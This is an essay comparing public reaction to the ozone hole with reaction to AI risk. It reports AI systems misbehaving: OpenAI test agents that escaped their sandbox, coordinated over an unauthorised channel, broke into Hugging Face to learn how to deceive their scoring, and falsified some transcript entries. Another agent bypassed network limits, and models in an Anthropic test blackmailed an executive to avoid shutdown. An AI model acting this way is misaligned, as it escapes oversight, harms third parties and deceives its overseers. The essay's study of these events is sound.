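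Immerwahr reviewed polls and ran five focus groups, with about 50 people in total, in 1997 and 1998. Most participants already thought global warming was serious, but they blamed it on greed, which they did not expect to change, and could not name a specific step that would help. The subject made them so uncomfortable that they kept changing it. In Phoenix, a school principal said that some of his students had learned at a conference that the Earth was cooling, and the group promptly agreed that there was no global warming. Immerwahr concluded that louder warnings might only make people feel more helpless. The groups were small and he offered his interpretations as hypotheses, but his findings suggest why people who fear a problem but see no obvious remedy may not support a policy to address it.

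### Few producers and favourable sums

Neither Ungar nor Solomon shows that public concern moved governments, and some good explanations of the treaty give the public little role. The simplest is that very few companies made CFCs. The United States had five producers, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. Speakers at the Washington symposium reported by Science News contrasted this with greenhouse gases, which nearly everyone on Earth helps to emit. With so few factories, governments could easily measure production and did not have to change the habits of millions of people. Producers could gain from a limit, because scarcity raises prices, and Congress began taxing CFCs in 1990 partly to capture the extra profit.

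The economist Scott Barrett and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein emphasise costs and benefits. Both use the EPA's 1988 estimates for the United States, given here in billions of 1985 dollars.

| Policy | Benefits | Costs | Benefits per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 170 |
| The same controls in the United States alone | 1,363 | 21 | 65 |

The second row matters most. The United States stood to gain enormously even if no other country did anything, so it had no reason to wait for the others or to cheat. In the estimates that Sunstein cites for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, the United States would have paid $325 billion for $12 billion in benefits to itself, or about 4 cents of benefit per dollar spent. On this view, the American government supported the ozone treaty and rejected Kyoto because of the costs and benefits to the United States,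 whatever the public felt about either. Barrett adds that the ozone treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made joining worthwhile for them too.

The cost-benefit explanation fits American policy well, but it fits the European Community less well. Europeans also stood to avoid a great many cancers, yet their governments resisted deep cuts until after 1987. European producers had spare capacity and valuable exports, and their governments listened to them. Personal risk still matters in the cost-benefit explanation, because most of the estimated benefits were avoided deaths from skin cancer. The cancer forecasts could therefore have influenced officials through the cost-benefit calculations, even if they did not frighten voters.

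### Experts, leaders and a timetable

Other explanations start with the experts. The political scientist Peter Haas describes an "epistemic community", a network of people who share beliefs about what causes a problem and what to do about it. For ozone it included Robert Watson, Richard Benedick, EPA officials and Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian microbiologist who ran the United Nations Environment Programme. They trusted the science, favoured acting before proof was complete and held positions that let them influence their governments. Edward Parson gives more of the credit to the formal assessments, which gave governments an agreed set of facts to use when arguing about policy.

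The diplomatic timetable supports those who credit expert networks. At the Vienna conference in March 1985, governments asked for further talks on a protocol to limit CFCs, aiming to finish within about two years. The British paper on the Antarctic losses appeared two months later, so governments had scheduled the Montreal negotiations before anyone outside a few research groups had heard of a hole. But expert networks cannot be enough by themselves, because climate scientists have had a large one for decades without getting a treaty as strong.

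Some writers credit the leaders. Eli Lehrer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, suggests that Reagan simply loved nature. Mario Molina told the Washington symposium that the president had persuaded the Senate to ratify the treaty. But the Senate needed little persuading, since it had called for deep cuts before Reagan chose his negotiating position. It approved the treaty by 83 votes to 0 on 14 March 1988.

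### Whether manufacturers were ready

Historians disagree about how close industry was to replacing CFCs in 1987. Those who think it was close note that substitutes for most sprays had been on sale for over a decade. SC Johnson (then Johnson Wax) advertised in 1975 that its cans would carry the words "Use with confidence". DuPont had also studied replacements for CFCs in other uses in the late 1970s and knew of promising chemicals. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont supported international controls partly because it expected to profit from selling the alternatives. If they are right, the treaty required relatively little of DuPont, the largest producer.

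Benedick and Parson argue instead that the limits on CFCs came first and made the substitutes profitable. DuPont had largely stopped its research around 1980 because the alternatives would cost more and nobody was requiring them. No company had a tested substitute ready to sell for refrigerators, insulating foam or cleaning electronic parts. Manufacturers did not begin joint safety tests of the leading candidates until January 1988, and HFC-134a, the main replacement in refrigerators and car air conditioners, reached the market only in the early 1990s.

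The two sides partly mean different things by "ready". Chemists knew which compounds might replace CFCs, but factories could not yet make them in quantity and nobody had finished testing them for safety. That was probably enough to cut CFCs by half, particularly in countries that still used them in sprays, but not for the complete phase-out that governments agreed to three years later. The less prepared industry was, the more credit political pressure deserves for forcing it to prepare.

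### DuPont's twenty days

DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs shows unusually clearly why one company changed its position. In 1975 it had promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone. In February 1988 three senators asked it to keep the promise. On 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused, saying that the evidence did not yet justify drastic cuts.

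On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, the review by more than 100 scientists that Watson chaired, published its main findings. It reported the losses over the Northern Hemisphere and found that CFCs were mainly responsible for the Antarctic hole. Mack McFarland, a DuPont scientist, had taken part in the review. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop producing CFCs.

Public opinion could not have changed much in those 20 days, so the panel's findings are the most likely reason for the timing. DuPont may have had other motives too. The treaty had already limited the market for CFCs, and a company that expected to sell the replacements had less to lose by acting early. DuPont may also have feared lawsuits or damage to its reputation if it kept selling a product that its own scientist had helped link to skin cancer. Public concern may therefore have mattered indirectly, because the company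 expected to face it.

### The treaty of 1987

The dates make it unlikely that a frightened public pushed governments into the 1987 agreement. There was little news coverage until that year, few maps of the hole were in circulation, and the negotiating timetable predated the discovery. The maps may have persuaded some delegates, but that would mean the evidence influenced officials directly rather than through public pressure. The National Association of Science Writers article on Craig Trumbo's study of global-warming news suggests that such direct influence is common. Trumbo found better evidence that coverage affected policymakers than that it made the public think the issue important.

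Public concern in the 1970s may have mattered more. It helped bring about the American spray-can ban, and Congress wrote its ozone test into the Clean Air Act while that controversy was still fresh. A later lawsuit over that test meant that American manufacturers might face controls their foreign competitors would escape. In September 1986 their lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, announced that it would accept an international limit. Its chairman, Richard Barnett, argued for "a global solution" in the December issue of EPA Journal.

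If this is right, worry about spray cans in 1975 affected the 1987 treaty through a law and a lawsuit, without any picture of a hole and long after most Americans had stopped thinking about ozone. The argument depends on a long chain of events, and Congress might have passed the same section of the law on scientists' advice, even without angry constituents. But this argument is consistent with the order of events, unlike the claim that the hole and its maps alarmed the public into demanding a treaty.

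### The phase-out agreed in 1990

Public pressure is a more plausible cause of the tightening in London. By then people in Britain and the United States were worried, British shoppers had helped to change the aerosol industry, and West German news coverage had been heavy for two years. In March 1989 the European Community's environment ministers, whose governments had resisted a 50% cut two years earlier, agreed to aim to phase out CFCs by the end of the century. Politicians who expected voters to notice could gain from acting early.

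Some versions of the argument still get the dates wrong. Stuff's *Do people care enough to save the planet?* says that the Green Party's 14.5 per cent of the vote in the European elections of June 1989 obliged Margaret Thatcher to reconsider her view of the environment. But she gave her Royal Society speech nine months before that vote and held her London conference on ozone three months before it.

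Scientific evidence also arrived in time to inform the treaty decisions. In NOAA's list of treaty decisions and assessments, the London agreement follows the 1989 assessment, and the 1992 Copenhagen agreement follows the 1991 one. DuPont had promised to stop producing CFCs, which made a phase-out look achievable, and a panel of engineers set up under the treaty had reported in 1989 that industry could replace most CFCs by 2000. A supporter of Haas or Parson could therefore explain the London agreement without mentioning public concern.

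Climate change offers a rough comparison. It also received heavy news coverage around 1989, and about a third of Americans worried about it a great deal, but the climate convention that governments signed in 1992 had no binding cuts. Without cheap substitutes and willing producers, public attention led only to a weak agreement, which suggests that it could not have ended CFC production by itself. Attention may have made governments act sooner on CFCs and set stricter deadlines than they would have on expert advice alone, especially in Europe, but nobody has been able to say how many years sooner.

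### Features of the ozone signal

The cases suggest that several features made ozone loss an effective public signal. The first four helped people notice and understand the danger, and the others helped governments act on it.

- Instruments measured the loss repeatedly, and independent groups could check one another's results.
- A simple picture and a familiar word, "hole", let people grasp the finding without learning the chemistry.
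- The harm was a disease that people already feared and might get in their own lifetimes.
- New events kept the subject in conversation for several years.
- Scientists could trace the damage to particular chemicals, which a small number of companies made.
- Those companies could develop substitutes at a tolerable cost, and most customers would hardly notice the change.
- Laws, expert assessments and treaty talks were already in place when public alarm reached its height.

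## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and public opinion on AI

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The break-in was in the news for weeks, and pollsters questioned Americans about AI before and after it. As with the ozone hole, readers can compare the order of events with the order in which opinion and policy changed.

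### What happened

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as "agents", copies of a model that use computer tools on their own to complete a task. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards for the test. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI says that the agents got out of the test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. It says this was an unintended result of the models' attempts to solve the test. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the break-in, but a commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

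Two researchers from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research examined the records at OpenAI's offices. They counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages through a channel OpenAI had not authorised (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had started looking for a way to cheat because OpenAI had unknowingly given them tasks with no valid solution.

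The 700 agents that took part were 58 per cent of those that used the channel, but a much smaller share of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched in these tests. If there were 20,000, about 3.5 per cent took part. OpenAI traced the intrusion to copies of two models, so the 700 agents were not 700 different AI systems.

### What the public could see

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It said an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, but it did not know which model was responsible. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its own data was safe. OpenAI discovered its part in the attack on 20 July. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.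 On 21 July OpenAI (2026) publicly named its own models as responsible.

No picture of the event was comparable to NASA's maps. *Hugging Face Confirms Data Breach Caused by Autonomous AI Agent* (Alger, 2026) used a stock photograph of a computer and binary code. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) had a drawing, and an August article in Fortune (2026) had a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Wijk and colleagues published graphs of the agents' messages per hour, which peaked on 11 July. The graphs came closest to the ozone maps because they showed real measurements, but readers needed several pages of explanation to see why the peak mattered.

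The press relied on numbers instead. The first was Hugging Face's count of more than 17,000 recorded events. After 26 August, when OpenAI and the outside researchers published their reports, the main figures were 700 attackers, 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages and files. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) gave all three but said the attack had lasted six days. The agents had been exchanging messages for roughly that long, but the attack took up only the last three days.

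People already knew stories like this from films. Under Hugging Face's announcement, one reader called the break-in the plot of *Terminator 2*, and another replied that it was *Terminator 3*. A writer for the newsletter Platformer called later details "the stuff of sci-fi". In Ungar's terms, the comparison with science fiction was a bridging metaphor, and it needed even less explanation than a hole in a shield. But everyone knows the films are fiction, and the comparison suggested a machine that hates people, whereas a Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) in July that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

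Nobody was visibly hurt. The agents obtained credentials, some private data and four private code repositories, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. The ozone warnings had given people a reason to change their deodorant or wear a hat, but someone who used neither company's services had no reason to do anything differently the day after the break-in.

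### How far outsiders could check the account

The evidence for who carried out the attack is strong because the two companies' records matched. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had saved, and Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

Outsiders had much less evidence about what had happened inside OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that neither company had given the exact date of the attack and that AI executives were demanding more detail. Wijk and colleagues later spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 full transcripts of agents at work. They took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they said any other important removals were noted in it.

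The evidence also had problems. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. About 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained entries that the agents had falsified, though only on a small scale. The researchers stood by their conclusions, but admitted that while drafting the report they had kept in mind that it might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

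Outside scrutiny corrected one part of the story. In July, OpenAI said the models had attacked Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main purpose was to learn how the automated scoring worked, so that the agents could deceive it. This explanation was arguably more disturbing for anyone worried about losing control of AI.

OpenAI had excluded its own handling of the incident from the investigation, so the public has only the company's account of whether it could have stopped the attack. According to that account, which is fairly candid, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents using the improvised message channel. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The company's incident response leaders did not yet understand what the channel meant.

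When the British Antarctic Survey reported low ozone, NASA could check the finding against its own satellite data, and neither organisation made CFCs. But most of what is known about the break-in comes from data collected by OpenAI, which also made the AI involved.

### Polls before and after

Americans were already worried about AI before July, especially about jobs. In August 2025, 71 per cent were concerned that it would put too many people out of work permanently, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March 2026 that seven in ten thought it would cut jobs. Fewer people, 53 per cent, feared in early June that it could put someone in their own household out of work, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). The only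 figure published after the break-in is from the Pew Research Center. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reported in August that 71 per cent expected fewer jobs, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Because that rise spans two years, it is weak evidence of how the break-in affected opinion.

Worry about children and fraud is harder to track. Views on AI's effect on education and privacy are imperfect substitutes, but both were negative in the spring. Quinnipiac found that a growing share of respondents thought AI did more harm than good in education. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports an April poll in which 63 per cent of voters said AI hurt privacy and 13 per cent said it helped, while 56 per cent said it hurt job creation.

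A break-in by AI agents should have had its clearest effect on fear of losing control. That fear was already common in August 2025, when 67 per cent in the Ipsos poll agreed that AI would have unpredictable consequences that people could not control. In September 2026, Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for the news organisation Politico, asking how likely AI was to destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17 per cent thought it almost certain, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, so 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk. The two questions are too different to show a trend, since someone could agree with the first while thinking only of the economy.

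Several pollsters asked whether AI was moving too fast, so their results can be roughly compared across the summer. The wording varied a little. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports on the *use* of AI, while the others refer to its development or progress. The May and June figures come from Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) and YouGov (2026), and the October figure comes from Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

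| Date in 2026 | Pollster | People asked | "Too fast" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Fox News | Registered voters | About 60% |
| Published 14 May | Economist/YouGov | Americans | 71% |
| 29 May–1 June | Economist/YouGov | Americans | 65% |
| *16–21 July* | *The two companies disclose the break-in* | | |
| Published 8 October | AP-NORC | Americans | 64% |

The October figure is no higher than the figures from before the break-in. The two Economist/YouGov polls were taken only weeks apart but differ by 6 points, so a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

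The Reuters/Ipsos series is better for this purpose because the same pollster repeated one question. The share of Americans who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in a poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. That was the highest since the series began in March, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The margin of error was 3 points. If it was the same in August, the margin for the change between the two polls is:

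√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

The 3-point rise is within that margin, so it may be chance. Even if it was real, both polls came after the break-in, so something that happened in September would be a more natural explanation for a rise between August and September.

Public concern about AI had several possible causes. A researcher had publicly left the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI might wipe out humanity, and his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* introduced its September findings by referring to that week's warnings. Job losses and the noise of new data centres were also making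 people unhappy with AI.

The longer trends began before the break-in. Gallup found that the share of respondents who thought AI did more harm than good was 40 per cent in 2023, 31 per cent in 2025 and 39 per cent in 2026. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about human extinction rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but went from 45 to 44 per cent among conservatives. If the break-in had alarmed the public at large, concern would probably have risen among conservatives too. The pattern looks more like AI risk becoming a partisan issue. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks very serious.

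The break-in may have affected opinion, but no shift in these polls can be credited to it. The second wave of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults from 16 June to 19 July, ending two days before OpenAI named its models. It repeated many questions from a wave in February and March. A third wave with the same wording would be a better test because it would show whether opinion changed faster after July than before, although by then it would also pick up the effects of events in September.

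### What companies and governments did

OpenAI's first measures were a response to the break-in. The company blocked the test on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its newest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It began a wider pause in September because another agent had got around network restrictions on 20 September, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

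By then, people in the AI industry were asking for more than pauses at one company. Staff issued a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds AI models, agreed with Amodei that development needed pacing. These people knew far more about the break-in than the public did, and it may have influenced them directly, much as the ozone maps may have influenced delegates in Montreal. But Anthropic had also found that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and those incidents could also have influenced them.

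METR used the incident to argue for regular investigations. According to The Decoder, it wants companies to log such behaviour systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst cases, or at least review the findings. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the break-in (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating AI companies, but Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that its inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so the public outcry cannot have started it.

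By late September, polls showed clear public support for slowing AI development. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent said slower development would be a good thing and 13 per cent a bad thing, and 73 per cent put safe development ahead of keeping America's lead. When Public First offered a starker choice, 48 per cent of Americans supported a pause and 31 per cent wanted development to continue. A Ukrainian-language report, *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), gives similar results for Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, where the break-in had affected few people directly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

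On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It came after the polls, which fits the popular account of the Montreal Protocol, but the companies did not agree to slow down, as the majority had asked. Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI.

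## Could a chart, a demonstration or a personal harm do for AI what the ozone hole did?

The Hugging Face break-in gave the public no map to look at, did no visible harm to anyone and produced no clear shift in the polls. AI risk might still become visible through researchers' charts of what AI systems can do, company and government tests in which models misbehave, or accounts from workers and families who say that AI has already harmed them. Each has some of the features that helped people notice ozone loss.

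### A chart of ability

METR's chart of time horizons is the nearest thing AI has to NASA's yearly maps. METR times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives the same tasks to AI agents. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that METR predicts the model would complete half the time. Readers often confuse this with how long a model can work alone. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page with the chart, explains the difference and adds that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

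To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. A simplified version is:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + task length ÷ time horizon)

A model with a two-hour horizon would have a 50 per cent chance of completing a two-hour task, an 80 per cent chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20 per cent chance of completing an eight-hour task.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, more than tripling each year. METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. At that rate, the horizon would grow about 17-fold in a year.

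Like the ozone maps, the chart repeats one measurement over several years, and a length of time is easier to grasp than a test score. But when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

METR has too few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 in its January 2026 set take a person eight hours or more. By the simplified curve, a model with a 20-hour horizon would complete a 16-hour task 56 per cent of the time, and one with a 40-hour horizon 71 per cent. If the set had 12 tasks of that length, the weaker model would complete about seven and the stronger about nine. Luck or a faulty task could account for that difference, so METR could not reliably distinguish the two. NASA had a similar problem in 1984, when ozone fell below the lowest of its standard profiles. NASA could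 extend the profiles by calculation, whereas METR has to write new tasks and find people to spend days on them.

A larger weakness is that the chart shows ability, whereas the ozone maps showed damage. A longer time horizon doesn't harm anyone by itself, and a rising line could alarm a safety campaigner but encourage an investor. METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could do every job, because METR's test tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike most work.

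A chart of AI ability is more like the record of CFC levels than the record of ozone. The British team's 1985 graph was persuasive because it showed the two together. AI has no agreed curve that shows harm growing as ability grows.

### Staged tests

A demonstration can directly show harmful behaviour that people understand without knowing how a language model works. In June 2025 Anthropic described an experiment in which it gave each AI model an email account at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Models from several companies blackmailed him by threatening to reveal the affair, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 per cent of runs.

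The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. These tests measure the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers. They were run under controlled conditions and do not show that a model could spread itself in the real world.

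Critics call such tests contrived. Anthropic conceded that its scenario left the model few options and placed the important facts conspicuously close together. It also said it knew of no similar case in real use. Some of the best criticism has come from the institute's own staff. In July 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on AI "scheming" to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and used too few controls. Summerfield's group accepted that the risk deserved study but wanted stronger evidence.

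The dispute resembles the argument over CFCs in 1974. Chemists could show in the laboratory that chlorine destroys ozone, but manufacturers could still call the danger speculative until somebody measured a loss in the atmosphere. The July break-in was closer to such a measurement than the blackmail test was, because nobody had planned the attack and the victim was a real company. But the break-in still began in a test with some safeguards switched off.

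### Harms people already feel

Job loss, fraud and harm to children need much less explanation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk (the possibility that AI could wipe out or permanently disempower humanity) came last in every demographic group. Most of the researchers work for campaign or policy organisations and wanted to find an effective message, so the study is better evidence of what engages people than of which risks are greatest.

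They say warnings of extinction fail because people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. The ozone case casts doubt on the first reason, since skin cancer also reminds people of death and they still paid attention to the warnings. It fits the third better, because sunburn and cancer were already familiar. Trippenbach and colleagues explain the success of anti-nuclear films the same way. Audiences in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities.

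They also found that few people searched online for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when searches rose as newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. The best-known case was that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI. A 2023 statement on extinction risk, signed by the heads of the leading AI companies, had produced no comparable rise. The searches show that people were paying attention, but they don't show what people wanted governments to do.

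Fraud can be just as easy to picture. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with what turned out to be fake versions of his colleagues.

People who feared skin cancer and people who feared for the planet needed the same controls on CFCs, because the chlorine that made the Antarctic hole also thinned the ozone over cities. With AI, age checks might protect a teenager from a chatbot, and bank controls might stop a fraud, but neither would keep a more capable model under its developer's control. Someone worried about chatbots could reasonably support age checks and think the problem solved, much as people who had given up spray cans could forget that refrigerators also used CFCs.

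Susan Solomon discussed AI in September 2025 on *The Crisis That United Humanity*, an episode of *Your Undivided Attention*, a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for safer technology. One of the hosts suggested that AI companions might bring a remote danger into daily life, as the discovery of ozone loss over the Arctic had done. *From Ozone to AI*, the center's newsletter about the episode, turned Solomon's three tests into a general rule that when a crisis feels personal, perceptible and practical, people act and institutions follow.

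Solomon, who said she was not an AI expert, was more cautious. She said CFCs had not earned the chemical companies enough to make them fight hard to keep the product, whereas AI companies are thinking about enormous profits. She concluded that AI would need more public engagement than there had been so far. She also thought AI was "just too new" for people to have much to compare it with.

The podcast's account of the treaty makes the precedent look easier than it was. The Center for Humane Technology wrote on the episode's page (2025) that representatives of all 198 member nations signed in Montreal. But Solomon told the hosts that about 25 countries joined at first, and the rest followed over more than 20 years.

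### The candidates compared

| | Ozone hole | Capability chart | Demonstration | Personal harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Ozone overhead, in Dobson units | Length of task a model completes half the time | Share of test runs with harmful behaviour | No agreed count of harms due to AI |
| Independent confirmation | Satellites and ground stations run by different groups | METR publishes data and code but keeps some tasks private | Others can repeat published tests but dispute their meaning | Courts, police and labour statistics can check some cases |
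| Traceable cause | Chlorine from CFCs, made by few companies | Named models from known companies | A named model, in conditions the testers chose | Clear in some frauds, disputed for suicides and job losses |
| Bodily harm | Skin cancer and cataracts, mainly from smaller losses elsewhere | None | None | Deaths in a few disputed cases, otherwise mostly distress or lost money |
| Available remedy | Substitute chemicals, after some development | None that follows from the chart | Better training, tighter controls or a delayed release | Age checks, fraud controls and help for workers |

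The best measurements of AI and the most personal harms from it concern different risks. That was partly true of ozone as well, but scientists could use the chemistry of chlorine to connect the Antarctic picture with the risk elsewhere. A campaigner who put METR's chart beside a story about a chatbot and a teenager would be asking the audience to assume a connection that nobody has established.

### What messages about AI risk change

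Experiments show that a warning can make people more concerned about catastrophe, at least for a few minutes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, roughly what would happen if one person in four moved up by one point. Participants in all groups still rated immediate harms as more likely.

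The study also tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment found no drop. This is fairly good evidence against distraction in individual readers, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that it does not settle whether governments and funders neglect present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the critics' further claim that talk of extinction increased investment in AI, because the release of ChatGPT could have caused both the talk and the investment.

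Longer texts can also change opinions. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic AI risk. Afterwards, the readers saw AI's effect on society as less positive and had less confidence in safety testing. It was unclear whether their views on losing control of AI had changed. The researchers asked different questions about testing and control before and after, so those two results are harder to interpret.

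A live event had a modest effect on an audience that was already worried. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard talk by Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who answered both times, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 15 who knew little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. There was no comparison group, and people who had just heard the speaker may have felt pressure to agree with him.

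It is harder to show that warnings increase support for policy. Wilson found in a small pilot study that 56 per cent of people said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation after reading a three-minute article about superintelligence. This is weak evidence, because people can easily overstate how much they have changed their minds.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women rated messages about AI. In July the script quoted the heads of AI companies to support its warning of catastrophe, which convinced liberals more than conservatives. In August Engagious replaced those quotations with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. People who had dismissed future dangers as fearmongering now found them plausible. But Engagious also changed other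 parts of the script, and it published no effect sizes.

Most participants had not heard of the break-in before the session, which may help explain why it hardly registered in national polls. A real incident can apparently persuade people once somebody explains it, but unlike the map of the ozone hole, it needs that explanation.

Focus group participants supported the six policies they heard about, whether or not they feared catastrophe. The policies included government testing, compulsory incident reporting and a way for companies to switch off AI in a crisis. Concern about jobs or children might therefore be enough to build support for measures that also help with loss of control. That would partly answer the objection that concern about personal harms leads people to support the wrong remedies, though participants didn't have to give anything up to agree with a policy.

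### Words and pictures

Human-like descriptions of AI seem to matter less than many critics assume. Hou and colleagues gave 718 people neutral articles in two versions, one using words such as "think" and "make decisions" to describe models and the other avoiding them. For 12 of 13 outcomes, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions. The study tested only a single reading, so it cannot show what years of such language might do.

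AI also has no metaphor as widely shared as the ozone hole. Myra Cheng and colleagues collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans over a year and reported in 2025 that the metaphors fell into 20 main groups. People increasingly described AI as warm and human-like, which is not the impression someone warning about AI would want to give. News illustrations often show glowing brains or humanoid robots, which contain no measurements and look much the same whether or not AI is improving quickly.

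Stories may be more useful for widening people's idea of what could go wrong. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), 79 per cent of the harms named by a control group fell into three categories: poorer health, loss of services and loss of privacy. People who read and discussed stories named a much wider range, equivalent to an even spread across about 13 of the 17 categories, compared with about five for the control group. But an academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* pointed out that a story that is easy to imagine may not describe the most serious risk.

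### Whether an incident would force action

Many people who work on AI governance expect a warning shot, an incident short of catastrophe, to prompt action where charts and arguments have not. Some campaigners have openly hoped for one, arguing that politicians ignore abstract dangers until something happens and that a frightening enough event would overcome the usual obstacles to a treaty.

Past disasters suggest that a shock leads to a treaty mainly when five conditions are already in place:

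- An international body has the expertise and standing to bring governments together.
- The cause is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- The most important governments have compatible interests.
- A workable remedy is available.

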